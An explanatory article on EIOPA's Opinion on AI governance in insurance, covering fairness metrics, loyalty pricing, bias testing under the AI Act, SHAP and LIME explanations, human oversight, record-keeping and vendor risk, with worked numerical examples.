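Suppose a fraud detector catches the same share of fraudulent claims in two groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest ones. If the groups have different fraud rates, the detector will flag a different share of claims in each, unless it flags honest and fraudulent claims equally often, which would make it useless. The share of flags that are correct will also differ, unless the detector catches no fraud or never flags an honest claim.

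If the insurer raised group B's flag rate to 17% to match group A's, it would achieve demographic parity but treat honest customers in group B worse. It would flag 170 of group B's claims, at most 50 of them fraudulent. It would therefore investigate at least 120 of the group's 950 honest claims, or 12.6%, compared with 10% in group A.

Using equalised odds for fraud detection depends on knowing which claims were really fraudulent. If each group had committed 100 frauds and investigators had missed half of those in group B, the records would still show 100 and 50. The detector's measured accuracy would then be wrong, and the difference in fraud rates would not exist. A firm that uses fairness measures therefore still needs to check its data.

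### Equal premiums and actuarial fairness

For pricing, EIOPA warns that some group measures could contradict actuarial fairness, which it describes as charging the same price to customers who bear the same risk. Suppose two equally large groups have expected claims of €300 and €400 per customer. Leaving expenses aside, an insurer could equalise the average premium by charging everyone €350, but each customer in the first group would then pay €50 more than the group's expected claims per customer, and each customer in the second would pay €50 less.

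A flat price satisfies EIOPA's literal wording, because customers with the same risk pay the same, but it conflicts with the usual, broader idea that premiums should reflect risk. An insurer would violate even EIOPA's narrower version if it priced individuals by risk but added €50 in the first group and subtracted €50 in the second. A customer with expected claims of €350 would then pay €400 in one group and €300 in the other.

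Competition makes it hard for one insurer alone to keep charging equal premiums. If a rival offers the first group €320, many customers in that group will leave, and those who stay may no longer pay enough to cover the €50 the original insurer loses on each customer in the second group. A law that applies to all insurers reduces this problem because no rival can openly base prices on the forbidden characteristic.

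Since the Test-Achats ruling, an insurer may not charge men more simply because they are men, even where that would be actuarially fair. But the ruling did not impose demographic parity, since average premiums for men and women may still differ through permitted factors such as engine size. EIOPA's warning is therefore correct, but a firm should not read it as permission to use any factor that predicts claims.

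### How useful is the list?

Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to delete the fairness measures because it saw no specific reference to the insurance industry. This was an exaggeration, since the draft already illustrated equalised opportunities with the marketing of an insurance offer and individual fairness with equal premiums for equal risks. But it gave no example from claims handling or fraud detection, where the group measures are easiest to apply.

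EIOPA kept all five measures and their examples, but added that research was continuing and that firms should treat the measures with caution. The examples remain a weakness because those for demographic parity and equalised odds come from recruitment, a high-risk use that the Opinion does not cover, and the one for calibration comes from medical diagnosis.

The example for equalised odds is also misleading. According to the annex, the measure would ensure that men and women have equal chances of an interview, but it ensures this only for equally qualified candidates. If 60% of male and 40% of female applicants are qualified, and the system invites every qualified person and nobody else, equalised odds holds although men are more likely to get an interview. Equal chances regardless of qualifications is demographic parity, which the annex illustrates with almost the same scenario.

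The Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA which definition of fairness it expected firms to use. EIOPA left the choice to each firm, based on its business model and use of AI. No single measure suits both fraud detection and pricing, so some freedom makes sense. But a firm could calculate all five measures and report only the one it passes. Supervisors would learn more if firms chose a measure before testing and explained why the alternatives mattered less for that system.

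### Pricing by willingness to pay

Group fairness measures can miss unfair prices. Suppose two motor customers each have expected claims of €300. The insurer charges €330 to the one who compares prices every year and €390 to the one who renews without comparing. If each habit is as common among men as among women, average premiums for the two sexes are equal. Only a test of individual fairness, which requires equal premiums for equal risks, would reveal the problem.

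Economists use the term differential pricing for price differences that reflect neither risk nor the cost of serving the customer. EIOPA refers firms to its 2023 supervisory statement on the subject, which identifies pricing practices that breach the duty to treat customers fairly and gives guidance on preventing them. Commain welcomed the reminder and argued that AI used to optimise prices should never lead to price discrimination.

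*Gepersonaliseerde beprijzing* (2021), a study of personalised pricing by the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM), divides a non-life premium into a cost component and a margin, and discusses how an insurer could determine the most a customer is willing to pay. Machine learning could help with this, since an insurer can train a model to predict who will leave after a price increase as easily as one to predict who will have an accident.

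In an April 2025 report, the AFM found that almost half of the non-life insurers it examined had higher margins on loyal customers, and that these did not reflect differences in risk. The study covered 31 insurers and 47.7 million car, home contents and liability policies from 2021 to 2023, according to *“Loyalty penalty” could mean €150 extra for car insurance* (Boztas, 2025). It compared customers who had stayed about two years with those who had stayed at least nine. An insurer was counted if even one of its products was affected, so the result does not mean that half of all loyal customers overpaid.

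The AFM then asked the insurers for explanations. Its *Uitkomsten gesprekken margepersonalisatie* (2025) reports that all of them denied using the length of the customer relationship to set premiums. Some welcome discounts had continued after the first year, usually because of technical problems. Other insurers had offered package discounts only to new customers, or had launched cheaper products that existing customers did not buy. Limits on annual price changes had also kept some premiums out of line with costs, especially in portfolios that insurers had recently bought. One insurer had deliberately reduced premiums for young drivers, who are more often new customers.

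The AFM did not attribute the differences to AI, and these explanations weaken the case that the Dutch findings show pricing by willingness to pay. But they strengthen the case for monitoring outcomes. If the insurers' account is right, loyal customers paid more even though no pricing model used loyalty as an input, so checking the inputs would have missed the difference. Several insurers told the AFM that they would adopt its method for continuous monitoring.

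The AFM allows some differences, but it expects margins not to rise after a customer's second year. Insurers whose margins rise after that must justify this in their product development and show that they weighed customers' interests fairly. The Dutch government said in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it saw no reason for further steps because the AFM could already act under existing law.

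### Complaints about unfair treatment

Customers who believe an AI system has harmed them should have access to redress. EIOPA does not expect a separate procedure for AI and, according to a footnote, a firm's existing complaints mechanism would normally suffice. The draft referred to customers "negatively affected" by a system, while the final text refers to those "harmed". The final wording could be narrower, since correctly refusing a claim affects a customer negatively but does not necessarily harm them in a legal sense.

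Commain argued that redress would protect customers effectively only if firms also had to tell them about any AI system used to provide their insurance. That would help a customer whose claim a fraud detector has wrongly delayed, but it would do less for a loyal customer who overpays, because customers have no other premiums to compare with their own. Complaints can correct individual errors, but a firm that relies on them to find bias will miss most of it.

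### Testing for characteristics a firm does not record

A firm can compare results by age or sex if it holds those data, but it usually has no record of customers' ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA for guidance on testing without such data, but the final Opinion contains none.

Insurers can test a model for bias by running it on invented customers who differ only in one characteristic, such as their address. This requires no sensitive data and shows how much a suspected proxy changes the price. But it does not show how the model treats real groups, whose members differ in many ways at once.

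A firm can also use public statistics on neighbourhoods. Imagine two equally large areas in which an ethnic minority makes up 80% and 20% of customers. After allowing for expected claims, customers in the first area pay €30 more on average. There are at least two possible explanations:

- If the extra charge depends only on ethnicity and is the same in both areas, members of the minority pay €30 / (0.8 − 0.2) = €50 more than other customers.
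- If it depends only on the area, neighbours pay the same whatever their ethnicity. The minority still pays (0.8 − 0.2) × €30 = €18 more on average, because more of its members live in the expensive area.

The firm cannot distinguish between these explanations using area averages. The averages can reveal a possible problem, but to measure it the firm needs information about individuals. It could ask a sample of customers to state their ethnicity, or estimate it from names and addresses. Either way, it would probably be processing special categories of personal data, which data protection law allows firms to use only under specific exceptions.

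The 2026 amendment to the AI Act created such an exception. The Act had previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process these data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a(2) extended that permission to organisations that develop or use other AI systems, including a motor insurer with a machine-learning pricing model. An annotated copy of the provision, EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, lists the special categories, among them ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm does not need this exception to test for bias on either.

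The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The firm must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The firm limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
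3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The firm deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed them.

A firm should therefore try neighbourhood statistics or invented customers first and, if they are not enough, document why. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to hire an outside specialist for the test. The deletion rule also complicates the regular monitoring that EIOPA expects, because a firm that has corrected a bias may need fresh data to check whether it has returned.

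Privacy advocates opposed loosening the rules. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists the processing of sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendment "weakens or complicates". An article on Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also raised the issue in a joint opinion in January 2026. The Parliament and the Council then raised the threshold for processing from "necessary", which the Commission had proposed, to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

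The privacy concern is legitimate, since a file of customers' ethnicity could enable discrimination if it leaked or reached the pricing team. Without such data, though, a firm may be unable to tell whether its model discriminates. The conditions are a reasonable compromise for a firm that wants to check its model, but they won't make a reluctant firm do so, because Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

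The exception also applies only to AI systems and models. If a conventional generalised linear model falls outside the AI Act's definition, an insurer cannot rely on Article 4a to test it with sensitive data, even though postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity in that model too.

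## Explaining, overseeing, documenting and securing a model

A firm must know how a model reaches its results before it can judge whether they are fair. EIOPA expects firms to ensure that the outcomes of AI systems "can be meaningfully explained" and to adapt each explanation to the people who will use it.

### Who should get which explanation

Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how a system works. For a motor pricing model, this would presumably cover the rating factors, the typical effect of each factor, the training data and the kinds of customer whose claims the model predicts badly.

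Firms should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. If customers ask, the firm should also explain, in simple and non-technical language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them. In the final text, EIOPA added that insurers that base a decision on an AI system should, where relevant, tell intermediaries. A broker may need to know this to advise a client whose application the insurer has refused.

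The explanation a customer receives could contain little useful information. EIOPA did not define "material impact", and a system's influence on a decision is not quite the same as the reasons for the decision. An insurer could reply that an automated system calculated the premium from the customer's details, which would be true but useless. The stated purpose of the explanation is to let customers make informed decisions, which supports asking for more. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, criticises earlier research for concentrating on insurers and regulators and producing rankings of factors that don't show what a customer could do differently. Most customers would rather know, for example, that driving less would cut their premium by €40 than see such a ranking.

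Insurance Europe argued that firms should be able to withhold details of fraud detection from some audiences, because fraudsters could exploit them. It accepted that auditors and customers with refused claims might still need some explanation. EIOPA wrote no exception for fraud, but its wording still allows insurers to withhold such details. For example, an insurer can tell a customer that a system flagged the claim and that an investigator then found an invoice dated before the accident, without listing the warning signs the system uses.

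### Simpler models and explanatory tools

The most direct way to make a system explainable is to use a simpler model. A firm can also set its prices with a traditional model and use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune it. For example, a gradient-boosted model might show that young drivers with powerful cars have more accidents than the insurer's generalised linear model predicts. The insurer can then add that combination to the linear model as a new factor, and its staff can still see how the model calculates each price. However, the linear model may miss other patterns that the complex one captures.

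If the complex model sets the price itself, the firm can use tools that explain a model from its inputs and outputs. EIOPA named two of these tools, LIME and SHAP, in the main text of its draft. The Actuarial Association of Europe feared this would look like an endorsement, and EIOPA moved the names to a footnote. EIOPA also accepted the association's suggestion to allow statistical explanations, provided firms justify and document them.

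LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains one result at a time. It varies a customer's details slightly, records how the price changes, and fits a simple model to those changes, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the real customer. The simple model is valid only for customers very similar to that one, and it can change with the choice of variants.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a result among the factors that produced it. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among the players. The share of factor *i* is:

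φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, *S* is any set of factors without *i*, |S| is the number of factors in *S*, and *v* is the price when the model uses only the factors in a given set. The second bracket is what factor *i* adds to the price when the model already uses the factors in *S*. The first bracket weights the sets so that the result is an average over every order in which the factors could be added.

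Suppose a motor insurer's base premium is €400. Its model charges €500 for a young driver alone, €440 for a city address alone and €580 for both. With two factors there are only two possible orders:

| Order | Added by youth | Added by city address |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | €500 − €400 = €100 | €580 − €500 = €80 |
| Address first | €580 − €440 = €140 | €440 − €400 = €40 |
| Average (SHAP value) | €120 | €60 |

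The two shares add up to €180, the difference between the premium and the base. Separately, youth and a city address would add a total of €140. The other €40 comes from their combination, and SHAP assigns half of it to each factor.

SHAP appeals to auditors mainly because of this exact addition. *SHARC* (2026), a paper on models for regulatory capital, recommends SHAP because it leaves no part of a result unexplained and gives no share to a factor that is absent. But the number of sets of factors doubles with each extra factor, and twenty rating factors already produce more than a million sets. Firms therefore often have to use approximations or shortcuts for particular types of model.

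### What a SHAP value does not show

In the example, moving to the country would save the young driver €80, because the price would fall from €580 to €500, even though SHAP attributes only €60 of the premium to the city address. A customer could mistake that €60 for the saving. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have made the same mistake, and have also treated a factor's share as its causal effect. The insurer's model has learned that city drivers claim more, but showing whether city traffic causes the accidents would require a separate causal model, because SHAP cannot do so.

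The values also depend on how the firm defines the price when only some of the factors are known. Suppose a different model charges young drivers €600 and others €400 and ignores the address. Half of all customers live in the city, and 80% of city customers but only 20% of rural ones are young. The average premium is then €500, and the average for city customers is €560. If the firm uses these averages, a young city driver's address receives a SHAP value of ½ × (€560 − €500) + ½ × (€600 − €600) = €30, although changing the address would never change the price. If the firm instead varies the address and keeps everyone's age fixed, the value is zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a research survey, lists this choice and correlated factors among the method's important limitations.

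*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows the opposite error in constructed models, where a factor that matters to the result has a SHAP value of zero. These examples do not show how often the problem occurs in insurance pricing, but they do show that a low value is poor proof that a model ignores a factor.

SHAP also cannot show whether a price is lawful. It would assign the same €60 to a city address whether the address reflects traffic or stands in for ethnicity. EIOPA expects firms to document and address the assumptions and limitations of such tools. For SHAP, this should at least include how the firm treats the unknown factors. The footnote describes both tools as local, meaning that they explain single cases, and a supervisor will also need to understand the model as a whole. Firms can average SHAP values over many customers for this purpose, but the average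 will have the same weaknesses.

### When oversight replaces explanation

Some systems remain hard to explain whatever tool a firm uses. Insurance Europe pointed out that large language models often cannot be explained in simple human terms, and warned that a strict explainability requirement could hinder the use of generative AI. EIOPA addresses this with the substitution rule, which lets a firm compensate with stronger guardrails, data governance or human oversight if there is no suitable alternative.

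EIOPA did not define "suitable alternative". An insurer that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from medical reports could have employees read the reports instead. If that counts as a suitable alternative, the rule would hardly ever apply. A more sensible test is whether the alternative does the job about as well at a reasonable cost, but the firm should then have to show the comparison.

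Oversight can replace an explanation only if the person overseeing the system can check its output independently. An employee can compare a summary with the original report, or a chatbot's answer with the policy terms, without knowing how the model works. But if a model gives a claim a fraud score of 87 out of 100 without reasons, the employee can only trust the score or investigate the claim from the beginning. An individual premium is even harder to check, because nobody can observe a customer's true expected claims.

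Checking automated decisions also takes time. If an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and employees spend three minutes checking each decision, the checks take 100 hours a day, or the full working time of more than 12 people. Employees who have less time will probably approve most of what they see.

Insurance Europe is therefore right about language models, but only for some uses. A customer whose claim is refused needs a reason they can contest, and an employee who merely approved the refusal cannot give one. If the employee read the file and decided independently, their reasons can serve as the explanation. The Actuarial Association of Europe suggested a firmer limit, which might restrict unexplainable models in high-impact uses. EIOPA did not adopt a ban, but it expects comprehensive testing of high-impact systems before and after release.

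### Who oversees what

EIOPA expects firms to set out roles and escalation procedures in writing. The table applies its list to a motor insurer's pricing model.

| Role | Task in the Opinion | Example for the pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Responsible for the overall use of AI; sets and communicates the policy | Decides whether a complex model may set prices |
| Compliance and audit | Verify that the use of AI is lawful | Check that the model uses no forbidden factors |
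| Data protection officer | Verifies that the processing of personal data is lawful | Checks the use of driving data |
| Actuarial function | Controls AI systems within its responsibilities | Assesses whether premiums will cover claims |
| AI officer or committee (optional) | Advises and coordinates | Keeps the departments' tests consistent |

In the draft, EIOPA expected compliance, audit and the data protection officer to "ensure" lawful use. EIOPA changed this to "verify" in the final Opinion, which is sensible because these functions check other people's work and cannot guarantee it. The list omits the risk management function, one of the four key functions under Solvency II. This is odd in an opinion on risk management, although EIOPA introduced the list with "in particular" and so did not present it as complete.

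Insurance Europe objected to the board's role, arguing that executives should define and communicate the AI policy because the board generally only oversees executives. EIOPA kept the role. In countries where insurers have separate management and supervisory boards, Solvency II's term for the board can mean the management board, so the objection is weaker there.

The Actuarial Association of Europe suggested that firms appoint a chief AI officer, possibly combining the role with another executive post, though some of its members doubted that firms needed a separate AI function. It also recommended actuaries for such work, which would benefit the profession it represents. EIOPA left the choice to firms. It did not answer the association's question about whether the data protection officer could also run the AI function, an arrangement that could leave the officer checking their own decisions.

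### Each decision or the system as a whole?

Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to accept oversight of the system as a whole ("human on the loop") instead of human involvement in every run ("human in the loop"). It proposed automated checks for low-risk uses, with people stepping in for material decisions and anomalies. The actuaries strongly supported a human in the loop as a way to protect people's right to challenge automated decisions.

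EIOPA used neither phrase in the final text. It expects effective controls throughout a system's life, trained staff, and guardrails that keep the system working as intended and protect customers' rights. These expectations don't require a person to approve each motor quote, so Insurance Europe largely got what it wanted for routine decisions. But EIOPA did not confirm that system-level oversight is always enough or specify which decisions need individual review. Data protection law separately entitles people to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

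Supervising a system as a whole works only if the firm reviews enough cases. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer in 1% of conversations. An employee who reviews 100 random conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 conversations, the chance falls to 5%. A small monthly sample is therefore a poor control if a single wrong answer could leave a customer uninsured.

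### Keeping records

Sampling and audits both depend on records. EIOPA expects firms to keep appropriate records of their training data, testing data and modelling methods. For higher-risk uses, Annex I gives an illustrative list of eleven entries:

- **Purpose and organisation:** the reasons for using AI, its integration into the firm's IT, and the staff involved.
- **Data:** how the firm collected the data, prepared them, and improves them over time.
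- **Model:** the technical choices, the code and data, the model's performance, and its security.
- **Impact:** an assessment of ethics and trustworthiness.

The entry on code and data is the most demanding. It covers the code of every deployed model, but it includes the training data themselves and all the settings, including random seeds, only for high-impact uses. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Training a gradient-boosted model often involves random samples of the data, so two runs can produce slightly different prices for the same customer. With the same data, code, settings and seed, an auditor should be able to rebuild the model that set a disputed premium. The auditor may also need the same software versions, which the annex lists under technical choices.

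A firm that finds this too burdensome may use other measures that keep the model auditable. Insurers need that flexibility for language models, because they don't have the training data or the seed for a model they buy. They can still record the model's version, its instructions, and the questions and answers.

The Actuarial Association of Europe asked whether reproducibility was an obligation of results, which a firm breaches if it cannot rebuild the model, or an obligation of means, which requires only reasonable effort. EIOPA did not answer directly, but it changed the wording from records that "ensure" reproducibility to records that "enable" it, which is closer to an obligation of means. The association asked the same about explainability, and there the wording moved closer to an obligation of results. In the draft, EIOPA told firms to "adopt the necessary measures to ensure" that they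 could explain outcomes, and in the final text it told them to "ensure" it. The substitution rule and the references to proportionality soften this requirement, so a supervisor who treated every unexplained output as a failure would misread the Opinion.

EIOPA set no retention period. The actuaries had asked for a proportionate one, partly because storing large datasets for years harms the environment. Old training data can also contain personal details that firms cannot legally keep indefinitely under data protection law.

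### Accuracy, drift and attacks

Firms should define how accurate, robust and secure each system needs to be and measure whether it keeps meeting those levels. The right measure depends on the task. If 10 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero, meaning it finds none of the frauds.

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. If repair costs rise after an insurer has trained its pricing model, the model will keep predicting claims at the old level. This problem is known as model drift. In response to the actuaries, EIOPA added references to model drift and deteriorating data to the final text.

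Insurance Europe argued that traditional accuracy measures do not work for generative AI, because the same question can produce different answers. Insurers can still measure accuracy, but it takes more work. For example, an insurer could put 200 questions to a chatbot five times each and have staff grade the 1,000 answers against the policy terms. If 40 are wrong, the error rate on those questions is 4%. The repeated answers also show how consistent the chatbot is.

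Systems should also withstand deliberate manipulation. EIOPA mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to mislead the model, such as a subtly altered photograph of a damaged car. Firms should test connections to other AI systems, since a weakness in one system can affect another. They also need fall-back plans. For example, a motor insurer might keep its previous pricing model ready and train staff to handle urgent claims without the AI system.

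### Systems bought from vendors

An insurer is responsible for the AI systems it uses even if another company built them. Insurance Europe argued that the record-keeping expectations should not apply to bought-in systems, because insurers often cannot see the training data or code. It thought insurers should only have to take reasonable steps to obtain this information, since providers have legal duties to share documentation. But those duties are strongest for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they may not help an insurer that buys a specialised tool for motor claims.

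EIOPA kept bought-in systems in scope and added practical guidance on them that was missing from the draft. Firms should obtain adequate information and assurances about a system's capabilities, limitations and training data. If a vendor withholds information to protect its intellectual property, the firm should reduce the resulting risk through contract clauses, external audits, or its own testing and monitoring.

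A small insurer has little chance of negotiating an audit of a large AI company, but it can test the product on its own past claims. It could discover, for example, that a damage-assessment tool underestimates repair costs for electric cars, even if the vendor never discloses how few electric cars were in the training data. The insurer would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model, so a contract clause requiring notice of updates may be more useful than a general promise of quality. EIOPA did not specify when a firm knows too little about a system to use it.

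No single insurer can remove the risk created by many firms depending on the same vendor. EIOPA and its counterparts warned in their July 2026 statement on frontier AI that AI-enabled attacks could exploit shared infrastructure and single points of failure. The accompanying announcement by EIOPA (2026) refers to continuing oversight of critical technology providers under DORA, which lets the European authorities examine these providers directly.

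### How insurers use generative AI

Dependence on vendors is already common, according to EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (February 2026), which covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. These insurers account for an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to a summary by the consultancy iason, *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). Sixty-five percent of insurers already used generative AI and another 23% planned to do so within three years, but most applications were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

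EIOPA (2026) reported in announcing its survey results that insurers mostly buy finished products or build on models that other companies have trained. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 27% of respondents used pre-trained models as they were, and 21% trained them further on their own data. It also reports that 38% used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant passages in the insurer's documents and passes them to the language model. An employee can then compare the answer with those passages. This doesn't explain why the model chose its words, but it makes it much easier to do the kind of independent check that the substitution rule depends on.

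The survey also found that 49% of insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. Mitton and Smith report that the share was almost 70% among users of generative AI. Insurers without a dedicated policy were not necessarily falling short of the Opinion, because EIOPA lets firms cover AI in their existing policies. Having one also does not guarantee comprehensive AI governance, which DLA Piper notes far fewer insurers had adopted.

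Respondents named hallucinations, meaning false or invented outputs, as the main risk of generative AI. Their controls included logging prompts and outputs and checking answers for consistency. Mitton and Smith recommend logs both as an audit trail and as an aid to explanation, since a firm can compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Logs would also help supervisors find out what a chatbot told a customer.

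These controls will be harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Agents made up only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey, 49 of them customer-facing and 35 in the back office, and most were at an early stage. Some simple agents were already in operation, such as chatbots that give customers information about their claims. An agent that reads a claim, requests missing documents and authorises payment could make a mistake at the first step and act on it at every later one. A log of the final answer would not show where the mistake occurred, so the insurer would need to record each step. It would also need to decide in advance which steps require a person's approval.
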